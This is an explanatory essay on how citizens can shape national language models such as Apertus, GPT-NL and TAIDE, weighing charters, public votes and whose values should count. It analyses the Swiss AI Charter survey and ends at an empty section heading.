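# Citizen participation in aligning national language models with local values and linguistic heritage

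## National language models and where the public can shape them

A national language model is a language model that a state or its public institutions build, fund or commission for the country's own languages and uses. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A few American and Chinese companies make most of the widely used models and decide how they answer questions about history, religion or politics. Since about 2023, several governments have paid for models of their own, and some of the institutions in charge have asked the public to help decide how the models should behave. Engineers call fitting a model's behaviour to what people want from it "alignment". Citizens can take part by contributing texts, writing example answers, voting on which of two answers is better, commenting on a list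 of principles or writing test questions. Each of these affects a different stage of the model's development.

### Four national projects

Apertus (Latin for "open") is the Swiss model. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025 and published its training data and code, according to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027. Users have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), but the original large version remains well behind open models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

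The Dutch model, GPT-NL, comes from the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The state has put €13.5 million into it, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. Partner organisations have been testing a beta version since February 2026. *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of Europe's national libraries, gives the end of the year as the expected release date of the public version. Even the public version will be open only to organisations, according to the NL Times article *Dutch government agencies to pilot homegrown AI model GPT-NL*.

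Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, a government body, began the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in 2023. Its engineers built the first models on Llama 2, from the American company Meta, and released one to the public in April 2024, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). In October 2026 the council's head told parliament that new models would appear before the end of the year and that people outside government could use them, the news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *國科會：TAIDE已進一步發展 年底前公布新模型*.

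South Korea is subsidising an AI service that uses several models. According to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026), all 52 million residents are to get a free chatbot and an agent that helps them deal with public offices, and domestic models must make up at least half of the service. The government picked three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to run it. They are due to launch on 15 December 2026, and their services were in final review when Korea JoongAng Daily published *Korea’s ‘AI for all’ launches Dec. 15*.

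Only some of the reasons governments give for the expense concern values. South Korea wants to rely less on foreign platforms and to overcome the digital divide, according to CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). The Dutch developers also have a legal reason for training GPT-NL from scratch, which is to avoid inheriting copyright problems or personal data from another model. Taiwan's case is the most directly cultural. Most of the Chinese text in the big commercial models comes from mainland websites, so their answers sometimes follow Beijing's view of history and often include mainland words that Taiwanese people seldom use. *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式AI 對抗中國內容影響*, published by 聯合新聞網, reports the fear that the next generation will come to understand its own language and culture by Chinese standards.

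How much of a model a country can shape depends on whether its engineers train it from scratch or adapt an existing one. The Swiss and Dutch teams trained theirs from scratch, which is slow and expensive. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put the computing cost of Apertus, the Swiss model, at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. Taiwan's TAIDE team takes foreign models, recently including Google's Gemma, and trains them further on Taiwanese material. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the team had an adapted version ready in four days. This approach saves a great deal of time and money, but nobody in Taiwan had a say in how Meta or Google trained the original models, and anything Taiwanese citizens contribute is added to that earlier training.

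### How engineers make a model, and what the public can add

Training on text comes first and takes most of the computing. Engineers collect a huge body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and after each prediction the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them from languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

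At this stage the public can contribute text, and so far institutions have contributed more of it than individuals. The Dutch national library gave GPT-NL out-of-copyright books and other written heritage, and in return has a say in the model's development. Commercial news publishers licensed their articles for payment (Computer Weekly, *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, 2026). A Content Board gives such suppliers a voice in the project's future. This is a limited form of participation, open to those who own or keep texts. Website owners can also withhold text by marking their pages as closed to AI training. The Apertus team applied such marks retroactively to older collections, removing more than 2.5 million documents.

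When lawmakers questioned Taiwan's digital minister about the state's own training corpus, he argued that the simplified Chinese text that fills the big models easily brings particular values and viewpoints with it, so Taiwan has to add more text of its own. The corpus then held about 1.1 billion tokens, and the lawmakers objected that it was tiny and consisted largely of repetitive administrative documents, as 邱 reported in *立委質疑國際AI模型偏愛中國語料？*. It has since tripled to 3.3 billion tokens from 200 agencies, but Apertus was trained on roughly 4,500 times as much. The small size matters less to a team that adapts an existing model, which takes far less text. The complaint about administrative prose still stands, because official letters contain little of how people talk, joke or argue.

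After this stage, a model does little more than continue text. In an example from the project's own presentation, GPT-NL (2026), the raw model was asked in which year *The Godfather* was first released. It correctly produced 1972, but then continued with 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on into the nineties. Instruction training corrects this. People write requests paired with good answers, and engineers train the model on the pairs until it answers the question and stops.

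Instruction training needs few enough examples that a modest group of people can make a difference. GPT-NL's annotators worked in pairs, one writing the request and the other the answer, and had produced about 10,000 examples by March 2026, or some 3 million tokens. One pass of instruction training took about 12 hours on 32 processors, compared with a month and a half on 88 processors for one pass over the main text collection. A few hundred committed volunteers from the public could plausibly write as many examples as GPT-NL has. However, the Dutch team found the work difficult for its annotators, and judged the examples they wrote for one task, simplifying difficult text, not good enough.

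The next stage is preference training. The model produces several answers to the same question, somebody judges which is better, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. GPT-NL's developers say this stage is meant to align the model with human preferences on matters such as safety and tone of voice. The public can contribute votes, which the French state collects on a website called compar:IA, or principles for judging the answers, as in Switzerland. GPT-NL's team spent 2025 on instruction training and left preference training for later. It also plans further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where public opinion has little to add.

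Whoever runs the finished model usually also gives it a system prompt, a written instruction that the software places before every conversation. A city might use one to keep its chatbot to official sources and to stop it from recommending a party before an election. The prompt changes none of the model's parameters, and an operator can rewrite it in an afternoon, so it is the easiest place both to add and to remove principles that a group of citizens has agreed on. Anyone who downloads an open model like Apertus can write a new prompt or train the model further, and the project's community lead knows of more than a hundred derivative versions. Principles that Swiss residents endorsed reach users of these versions only if the makers left them in place.

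Testers evaluate the model throughout the process by asking it a set of questions and scoring its answers. The public can supply the questions and help decide which answers count as good. The Dutch are now testing whether GPT-NL improves Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use and that handled close to 70,000 conversations in 2024. Residents who write to Gem could say whether they found out what they wanted to know, but they would be judging the whole service, not just the model. For example, when the Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool for residents, the tool gave a wrong answer about the city's population partly because the search software had picked an outdated source.

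### Votes and charters

Public votes and public principles both enter at the preference stage, but they carry values into the model in different ways.

A preference record holds a question, two or more answers and a mark for the one that a voter judged better. Suppose the question is whether a woman should give up her job to look after her father. One answer emphasises her duty to him and the other her career, and the voter chooses the first. The voter may believe in filial duty, or may have chosen that answer because it was shorter or kinder in tone, or because the other contained a mistake. The record need not include the reason. Training on thousands of such records moves the model towards whatever the chosen answers have in common, without anyone having to write down what that is.

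One advantage of voting on a model's answers is that people often recognise a good answer without being able to explain what makes it good. Voting also lets people with no patience for documents take part in a minute. But the values stay unstated, so a citizen who dislikes the result has no written statement to object to, and even the engineers must guess from the votes which preferences they have trained into the model.

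A charter, also called a constitution, is a list of principles for a model's behaviour, written before training starts. The Swiss AI Charter has eleven articles on matters such as sustainability, personal autonomy and human agency. The Apertus team drafted it and then asked a small group of residents whether they agreed with it. To apply it, the team asked Apertus questions on controversial issues, and a second language model scored how well each answer followed the charter. Training rewarded high-scoring answers and penalised low-scoring ones.

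Anyone can read such a text, quote it and propose an amendment, but the text leaves open how to apply it. Suppose someone asks Apertus whether Switzerland should ban short domestic flights. Sustainability is a reason for a ban and personal autonomy a reason against one, and eleven short articles can hardly settle how to balance them for every question of this sort. Swiss researchers wrote the principles, but during training, scores from a judge model determined what the principles required in each answer. The judge was Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Swissinfo lists Qwen among the model families that are open to download but don't necessarily come with full training data.

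That need not have gone badly, because comparing an answer with a written rule is easier than forming a view of Swiss politics, and a capable model may do it well whatever its origin. But residents who approve a charter have approved only part of what shapes the model, because the judge shapes it too. Developers could narrow the gap by having residents score a sample of answers themselves and comparing their scores with the judge's. Votes and charters also do not give the public authority over a project. Sanders and Schneier observe that Apertus is largely independent of Switzerland's political institutions by design, because its scientists do not want to yield decisions about their own work.

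### Language, culture and values

Language, culture and values are separate aims for a national model. Command of the language means writing correct, idiomatic text in the local variety. Knowledge of the culture means getting the country's institutions, customs and history right. Agreement with local values means giving answers that people there would endorse where the facts do not settle the matter. People who promote national models tend to mention all three together. TNO, for instance, argues that using the leading commercial models in Dutch is "little more than a translation of English data", and that they therefore suit Dutch contexts, culture and values less well.

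A chatbot can write a language well and still get the local values or culture wrong, as an invented example shows. In the Swiss canton of Glarus, citizens vote on laws and the tax rate at the Landsgemeinde, an open-air assembly held every May. A resident asks a chatbot in German whether it is worth going. The chatbot replies in faultless German that the assembly meets on the first Sunday in May, and that voters raise their voting cards while the presiding official judges the majority by eye. These facts are right, but the chatbot then tells her to stay at home because taxes are too complicated for ordinary people and the cantonal government should decide them. That advice runs against direct democracy, which the Apertus team names among the civic traditions behind its charter. A different reply, in equally good German, could support direct democracy by urging her to take part, but get the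 culture wrong by promising that her ballot will arrive by post, when people vote at the Landsgemeinde in person.

Taiwan already scores the aims separately. A test centre under its Ministry of Digital Affairs tests models on the Chinese and social studies papers of the university entrance exam and on "Taiwan values". A model called ACE-3 got full marks for Chinese and for values and 94.6 for social studies, according to 聯合新聞網's *最懂台灣價值 APMIC模型ACE-3躍升數位部AIEC評測全球第一*. Another Taiwanese company trained open models such as Gemma further, and its three versions scored 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1 on values. 聯合新聞網 reported in *台智雲主權AI模型「懂台灣」 AIEC榜單350億參數以下居第2、第3* (2026) that some had improved by more than 70%, which means they had started below 0.6. Further training can evidently raise a values score substantially without a change of base model.

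Both sets of figures come from companies advertising their products. The perfect score for values is also harder to interpret than a score on an entrance exam in Chinese, which has right answers that teachers can defend. The right answers on a values test depend on somebody's decision about what Taiwan's values are, so a perfect score shows that the model's answers match the views of the people who wrote the test.

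The three aims therefore need different participants. Fluent speakers can correct a model's Romansh or Taiwanese, and how well they know the language matters more than how many are consulted. Librarians, teachers and local residents can check cultural facts against sources. Values can be checked only against the views of the population itself, whose members disagree, so a developer has to choose whom to ask.

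## Whose values should count, and how much say they get

"Local values" could mean the values of a country's citizens, its residents, the speakers of its language or the people who use the model. These groups overlap, but they would often want different answers from the model. An institution that builds a national model also has to decide whether the people it consults will only give opinions or will make the final decision.

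### One question, several publics

An invented case helps to compare the groups whose values might count. In a village in Graubünden, the only Swiss canton where Romansh is an official language, most children now speak German at home, a few families speak Romansh, and some parents who work in the hotels speak Portuguese. A mother asks the national model whether the village school should keep teaching in Romansh or switch to German. Any good answer would include the same facts, such as what the law allows and how children fare when they learn in two languages. Whether the model should also recommend a language, and which one, depends on whose values it should follow.

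The country's legal constitution is the easiest source of values to start with. Citizens or their representatives have adopted it, it already exists in writing, and it gives minorities some protection against a passing majority. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a Danish proposal for a charter that the public keeps revising, treats existing law as the minimum for any such charter. The Apertus team (EPFL and its partners) also started from the constitution, basing the Swiss AI Charter on values such as federalism, multilingualism and neutrality.

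Under the Swiss constitution, the cantons run the schools, and the federal government supports Graubünden's efforts to preserve Romansh. A model that followed the constitution would lean towards Romansh but could not tell the mother what this village should do, because constitutions mostly regulate the state and don't cover ordinary advice. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares aligning a model to judging, since judges also face cases that rules and precedents do not settle. In those cases, judges turn to considerations such as justice or policy, and Caputo asks whose values should guide them.

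The Swiss charter leaves the same gap. The model should avoid irreversible steps by default (clause 5.4), which favours keeping Romansh, because a village that stops teaching it will find it hard to start again. The model should also present information neutrally (clause 7.4), which favours making no recommendation, and prefer local solutions (clause 7.5), which leaves the decision to a village where most families speak German.

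A government could instead follow what most people want now. Taxpayers fund the model, their views change faster than any constitution, and democracies settle most disagreements by counting each person equally. But the answer to the mother would then depend on whether the government counts opinion in the village or across Switzerland. Most people in the village may want German, while most people in Switzerland may well like the idea of keeping Romansh alive, since their own children will not sit in that classroom. Romansh speakers, about half a percent of the Swiss population, can't be sure of winning either vote.

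Counting all speakers of a language, regardless of where they live or their citizenship, seems to fit the purpose of a language model better. Flemish Belgians could use a Dutch model, and many foreigners in Zurich write German at work every day but cannot vote. However, most languages are spoken across borders. Far more French speakers live in France than in Switzerland. Nearly all Mandarin speakers live in mainland China, so Taiwan would have to give most of the say over its model to the public whose influence worries it. In the Graubünden case, this rule would include Romansh speakers who left for Zurich long ago. Many of them would probably want the school to keep Romansh, without bearing any of the burden, while the Portuguese-speaking parents of its pupils would have no say.

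Those parents do get a say if everyone affected by the model's answers gets one. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this idea its best-known form. In the version that Beltoft and colleagues adopt, a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. This test is demanding, because even a large majority is not enough. It is also hypothetical, because it concerns what people could accept after hearing each other's reasons, not what they think today.

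Romansh speakers could hardly accept a model that followed the rule "recommend the more useful language", because if every village took that advice, their language would disappear from schools. A Portuguese-speaking father whose son is still struggling with German would find it hard to accept the opposite rule, "always recommend the endangered language". Both sides might accept an answer that explained the consequences of each choice, described bilingual schooling and left the decision to the village.

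It is hard to say who is affected, though. Apertus presumably has many users outside Switzerland, and future pupils in the village cannot take part in any discussion. Somebody also has to judge what all these people could agree to, and will be tempted to conclude that their own opinions are acceptable to everyone. Asking the people concerned partly guards against this.

Minority and indigenous communities have a special claim where their own heritage is at stake, because they know it best and lose most if a model gets it wrong. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that developers who aim for universal values end up aligning their models with a narrow group. People outside that group may find their perspective missing from the model's account of history, or find themselves stereotyped. Peter and Devlin want to give particular communities more control, tailored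 to particular uses. Some indigenous peoples already claim control over who can access data about them and how it is used, under the name Indigenous data sovereignty.

A Romansh language association would probably tell the mother to keep Romansh, since school is one of the few places where children from German-speaking homes learn it. But a Romansh-speaking father might prefer German for his daughter's career, and the association may not speak for him. Peter and Devlin themselves describe cultures as the product of continuing argument within communities. The community's claim also seems stronger on some questions than on others. How the model spells Romansh words or retells a local legend is mostly the community's business. The choice of language at the village school also affects other people's children and the municipal budget, so the community should be heard on that question but should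 not have a veto.

Any of these groups could want something unjust, which is why universal human rights are proposed as a limit on all of them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, set a precedent by taking much of its 2023 charter from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because it considered the document to represent broad human values. In the village, such a limit would stop the model from endorsing a plan to keep Portuguese-speaking children out of the school, or to punish pupils for speaking Romansh in the playground, however many residents were in favour.

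The village could still choose either language without violating human rights. Under clause 3.8 of the Swiss charter, the model should distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking contested partisan positions. It therefore has to treat schooling in one's own language either as a right, as a campaigner for Romansh would, or as a question of school policy, as a neighbour might.

The candidates therefore differ mainly on what the model should recommend. The village majority would probably have it recommend German, while the language association and the emigrants would have it recommend Romansh. The constitution and Habermas's principle both point towards explaining the options and leaving the choice to those responsible. It would help if the model never made recommendations on disputed matters, but somebody's priorities would still shape its answers, because an answer that opens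 with the children's job prospects will read differently from one that opens with the decline of the language. No candidate suits every question. Law and human rights work best as limits, and communities have the best claim on their own heritage, but for disputes such as this one the developer needs to hear from the people who will live with the outcome.

### From agreement to justification

Suppose a survey found that 60% of residents wanted the model to recommend German. This would show what residents want, but several other things would also have to be true before it was a good reason to train the model to do so.

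The respondents would first need to know what they were choosing between. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an American article on government programmes in poor neighbourhoods, describes surveys in which mothers ranked small playgrounds as their top wish. Most of the mothers did not know their options and assumed that they might get something useful if they asked for something small. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might not have ranked playgrounds so high. Swiss residents who wrongly believed that pupils taught in Romansh never learn proper German would likewise be judging a situation that does not exist.

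Well-informed majorities can be wrong too. In 1959, two thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected women's suffrage at the federal level. A chatbot that followed majority opinion then would have told women that they should not vote. Women, the people most affected, could not take part in the referendum, so the result also depended on who was allowed to vote.

The real Swiss survey measured agreement with general principles. EPFL and its partners asked 163 residents about the charter, and more than nine in ten of those who gave an opinion endorsed each article. The team concluded that the results "give us confidence that the Swiss AI Charter captures shared Swiss values". This is a reasonable claim about opinion, if somewhat bold for so small a survey. But the questionnaire presented each article as a "hypothetical principle" for a chatbot "like ChatGPT", so respondents were not agreeing to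 a particular use of the charter in a national model.

Their agreement also doesn't settle how the model should answer a particular question. About 95% endorsed the article on collective decision-making, but a respondent could support all eight of its clauses without knowing which should take priority when a mother asks about the village school. In training, the judge model decided this by scoring each answer from 1 to 9, and it was instructed not to explain its scores.

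High agreement can hide the objections that matter most under Habermas's principle. If 95% of people accept a rule and the remaining 5% are the people it would burden, the rule may fail his test. A survey may also miss such people altogether. A random sample of 163 Swiss residents would include, on average, fewer than one Romansh speaker.

Developers looking for the right answers still have a reason to consult polls, because a public institution needs legitimacy as well as correctness. An answer is correct if there are good enough reasons for it. An institution is legitimate if it has the right to make the decision, so that people who disagree still have reason to accept the result. Courts and tax offices need both, because the losing side seldom believes that the decision was correct. So does a model that taxpayers fund and that a town hall may use to answer their questions. If the developers'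 only defence is that their values are the right ones, residents with other values have no reason to accept those values.

A poll gives only a little of this legitimacy. It is evidence that the public would probably not reject a principle, and developers may learn from it that many people dislike one. It does not give respondents the authority to decide for everyone else or let them change the text. An institution that wants more legitimacy has to give participants information, time to hear opposing views and some power over the outcome.

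### Leaving the principles to experts

There are some good reasons to let developers write the principles. They know how models react to wording, and a few authors can keep a text consistent. They can also avoid making promises that nobody can keep. According to Peter and Devlin, OpenAI's researchers admitted in an early paper on preference training that no one can train a system to suit everyone's preferences, and they deliberately aligned their model with a specific group of people. Someone has to write the first draft in any case, and whoever designs a public process makes choices that no public has yet authorised.

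Experts may also protect a charter from sabotage. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which 1,000 citizens proposed rules and a committee of 50 voted on them. When at least three quarters of the citizens acted in bad faith, the typical charter stayed free of harmful rules if developers held 75% of the seats, but harmful rules took over if developers held only 25%. The researchers assumed that developers always meant well, so their results support reserving seats for trustworthy people but don't show that developers are trustworthy. They also assumed an extraordinary number of saboteurs, and they acknowledge that reserving so many seats reduces the citizens' power.

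The main reply to the experts is that their expertise covers only part of the job. An engineer can predict how a model will respond to the instruction "protect minority languages", but that does not make her an authority on whether the village should keep its Romansh school. Experts can also misjudge what people need. Arnstein reports that planners in Denver assumed poor residents paid high prices at local shops because they needed courses in consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the courses and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood.

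Anthropic's current charter for Claude, whose main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, gives reasons for every rule. Beltoft and colleagues still call it illegitimate, partly because the company now relies on its own arguments where it used to draw on recognised outside sources. This seems harsh for a private company whose customers can go elsewhere, and publishing the reasons at least lets critics dispute them. The complaint has more force against a public model, because residents cannot easily choose another local government. It would be reasonable for experts to draft the text and explain the effect of each wording, while the public has a real say over the disputed value judgements.

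### How much power participants have

Arnstein's article is about whether people have a real say. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor American neighbourhoods, and she thought officials often used the word "participation" to disguise how little power they were giving away. She defined citizen participation as citizen power and arranged its forms on an eight-rung ladder. The examples from national models in the table are invented.

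| Rung | What happens | Example for a national model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use citizens to create an appearance of support | A ministry advertises a citizens' board that it never consults |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to correct the citizens' attitudes | Critics of the model attend workshops on trusting AI |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens what they have decided | Developers publish a finished charter |
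| 4. Consultation | Citizens give opinions, with no assurance of any effect | Residents rate the charter in a survey |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, and officials keep the right to decide | A few residents join a committee that developers control |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials negotiate | Changes need the consent of both residents and developers |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the votes | A residents' assembly has the final word on certain articles |
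| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | An association of speakers owns the model and hires the engineers |

On Arnstein's eight-rung ladder of citizen participation, the two lowest rungs are non-participation, the next three are tokenism and the top three are citizen power. The Swiss charter survey is a consultation, which Arnstein counted as tokenism. GPT-NL's Content Board for text suppliers could be placation, also a form of tokenism, or partnership, a form of citizen power, depending on whether its members can block a decision.

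Arnstein acknowledged some of the ladder's limits herself. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither citizens nor officials are united groups. The second point matters for national models because full citizen control could mean that German speakers decide about Romansh. A higher rung is also not always better. The Denver planners were only consulting the residents, yet they changed their plan. Beltoft and colleagues therefore ask designers only to state which rung a process is on and why. This is a minimum requirement, and meeting it does not make a process fair, since a ministry could openly announce that it would ignore all comments.

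Participation washing means pretending to give people influence while using their involvement to legitimise the organisers' own plans. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against this practice, which they had seen in international development, city planning and corporate design. For example, when cities require participation workshops before they grant a building permit, planners may hold the workshops and then disregard what people tell them.

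Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation in machine learning. In participation as work, people supply data or labour, often unknowingly and without pay, for example when they identify photographs to prove to a website that they are human. Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views. Participation as justice means lasting partnerships that benefit both sides. Arnstein's ladder has no obvious place for participation as work, which matters a great deal here because someone who votes on two chatbot answers is producing training data, whatever else the vote may express. Sloane and colleagues think that people who do such work should be able to consent, opt out and receive compensation. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, people must at least know that they are participating.

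The charge of washing can also be unfair. A small survey is not a sham if its organisers say it is small, and the Swiss team says it plans to open the charter to wider participation. A useful test is whether a different public response would have led to a different model. Organisers can make this easier to check by announcing in advance, for instance, how much opposition would make them rewrite an article.

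### What organisers owe participants

Organisers' duties to participants depend on what they have promised them. In a consultation, the organiser keeps the decision and should say so before people take part. It should also explain which parts of the charter or model can still change, describe the realistic options and say what it will do with the answers. Afterwards it should publish a summary of what people said and what it changed as a result. This last duty is the easiest to neglect. Anthropic drew up a set of principles with the help of about 1,000 Americans but, as Peter and Devlin point out, adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models.

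An advisory vote creates a stronger expectation that the organiser will follow the result, because it produces a winner. The organiser should decide the question, the options and the list of eligible voters beforehand, publish the full count and respond to the result by a set date. It may still depart from the result, but it should give reasons specific enough to dispute. If residents had voted for neutral answers on the school question, for example, citing "technical constraints" would be too vague. The organiser could instead report that training the model this way made it worse at explaining the law, and publish the test results.

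A binding decision means the organiser gives up the right to overrule participants within an agreed area. The organiser must therefore have the authority it hands over, and must explain the legal and human-rights limits at the start, not after an unwelcome result. Participants need technical advice from people who do not answer to the developer. Arnstein found that citizens on official boards had influence only to the extent that they had good technical help and the support of an organised community. People who do not take part also need protection, especially small groups who would bear the burdens of a decision.

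Even then, the organiser cannot guarantee the model's behaviour, because training a model on a text does not ensure that it will follow the text. The organiser can promise to train on the agreed text, test the model against it, publish the failures and keep the text unchanged until participants or their successors agree to a change. This promise has to cover the system prompt too.

### When the state defines local values

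A government can also define the country's values itself without consulting the public, as China's does. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bars them from inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The core socialist values are a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. The party decides what they mean, and citizens have no independent body to appeal to. This matters more than the wording of the list, which a reader could endorse almost entirely, since it includes democracy, freedom and equality as well as patriotism.

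The rules took effect in August 2023, and Xinhua, the state news agency, still presented them as part of China's regulatory framework in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The internet regulator's December 2025 draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities include the same duty to uphold core socialist values, according to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026).

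Much of the enforcement concerns abuses that other governments also fight, such as faked voices and content harmful to minors. But a campaign that the regulator launched in April 2026 also targeted AI content that distorts classic literature and traditional cultural works, or that contains "harmful values", as Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports. Protecting literary classics from garbled AI versions may appeal to people who want national models to preserve a culture, but it is risky because the same officials can call an unwelcome reading of history a distortion.

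In 2020, parents in Inner Mongolia kept their children home in protest when the authorities replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in several school subjects. If a parent there asked a chatbot whether the school should go back to teaching those subjects in Mongolian, the chatbot's provider would have good reason to avoid any answer that supported the protest, whatever most of the Mongolian-speaking minority thought.

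Values defined in one country can also affect models built in another. In Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?*, Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, warns that software developed for autocratic systems affects the software that democracies use. Apertus may be an example. Its judge model was a version of Qwen, which the Chinese regulator lists among the services that have tightened their review of training and output content. This does not show that Chinese policy influenced the Swiss scores, and there is little reason to expect it on most Swiss controversies. A check by residents matters most on questions about Taiwan or minority rights.

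Democracies also write values into law, and the Swiss charter borrows from a constitution, but people in a democracy can contest those values. Swiss voters can amend their constitution, and critics can attack the charter in the press without fear. Elections alone do not remove the risk, however. A future Taiwanese government, for example, could change the right answers on the "Taiwan values" test to suit its policies. A ministry can guard against this by leaving the text to a body whose members it cannot dismiss, publishing every question and expected answer, and giving residents a way to challenge either.

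## Writing a charter of values and asking residents whether they agree

The Swiss team published the values it used to train Apertus and asked residents whether they agreed with them. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the model's first version, includes the whole charter, the survey question and the share of respondents who chose each answer. Outsiders can therefore check the method and the arithmetic.

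### How the researchers wrote the charter

For most requests, such as a maths problem or a job application, people broadly agree on what makes an answer good. The team scored answers to those requests with an existing program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The team did not trust such programs on moral, political and cultural controversies, where preferences vary a good deal between countries. For these questions, such as whether parents should have the right to take their children out of certain lessons, it wrote a charter, following Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

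Version 1.0 of the charter dates from August 2025 and is a little over two pages long. It consists of a short preamble and the eleven articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, 68 in all. Some clauses clearly reflect the Swiss values that the researchers started from. For example, the model should seek consensus instead of winner-take-all outcomes (clause 7.1), avoid taking sides too soon (3.7) and collect as little personal data as possible (8.2). Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not explain how they turned these values into clauses or which other versions they considered.

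Much of the rest would suit a chatbot in any country, and the text does not mention Switzerland after the preamble. Article 1 opens by requiring answers to be helpful, harmless and honest, a formula that Anthropic's researchers had already popularized. Other articles cover sound reasoning, dangerous requests and honesty about being a machine.

A few clauses are politically contestable but easy to miss among so many reasonable ones. Under clause 7.6, the model should "encourage steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". This is not a neutral position, although many Swiss people would recognise their country in it. In a 1989 referendum, more than a third of Swiss voters chose to abolish the army. If someone asked Apertus about a new proposal of this kind, clause 7.6 would favour the opponents, while clause 7.4 would require the model to present the information neutrally.

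### What the survey asked

The team recruited its 163 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through the Decision Sciences Lab at ETH Zurich. Each respondent read the eleven articles one at a time, in random order and in full. After each one came the same question: "When interacting with human users, to what extent should AI chatbots follow this principle?" Respondents chose one of five answers:

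- Always/definitely yes
- Usually/probably yes
- Neutral / Unsure
- Usually/probably not
- Always/definitely not

In a second task, respondents put the eleven principles in order of importance by dragging them up or down a list.

Two features of the main question make the answers harder to interpret. Respondents gave one answer to a whole article, so someone who objected to clause 7.6 but liked the other seven clauses of Article 7 could not say so. The answer options also combined how often a chatbot should follow the principle with how sure the respondent was. No option fit a respondent who was certain that a principle should usually apply, so someone who chose "always/definitely yes" did not necessarily want a rule without exceptions.

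### What residents answered

The table gives the results from Hernández-Cano and colleagues in percent. The totals for yes and no are sums of their published shares, and the last row is recalculated.

| Article | Always/definitely yes | All yes answers | Neutral or unsure | All no answers | Agreement rate as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2 | 93.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 99.4 |
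| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1 | 96.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3 | 91.4 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 95.4 |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3 | 97.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6 | 92.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 61.8 | 88.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0 | 87.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6 | 90.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 96.4 |
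| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5 | 86.0 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2 | 91.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1 | 88.5 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 95.8 |
| Average as printed | 71.8 | 90.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 97.3 |
| Average of the eleven rows | 71.2 | 91.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 96.4 |

The team's main figure is an average agreement of 97.3%. It calculated agreement as the share of yes answers among all yes and no answers, leaving out people who were neutral or unsure. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on professional boundaries, under which the model should explain medicine, law and finance without giving advice that requires a licence. Strong support was highest for preventing harm, and almost nobody rejected any article outright.

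Leaving out neutral answers makes sense if those respondents had no opinion, but some may have chosen "neutral" because they liked half of an article and disliked the other half. Counting the neutral answers lowers average agreement to 90.8% and changes the order at the bottom. The articles with the least agreement are then sustainability (86.0%), collective decision-making (87.5%) and professional boundaries (88.1%). These gaps are too small to mean much in a survey of this size.

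The ranking task was the only part of the survey in which respondents had to put one principle ahead of another. They ranked knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin, and also considered human agency and preventing harm important. Collective decision-making, sustainability and resolving value conflicts ranked lower. The team did not give these priorities to the judge model, whose instructions contained the text of the charter but no weights for its articles.

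### Figures that do not add up

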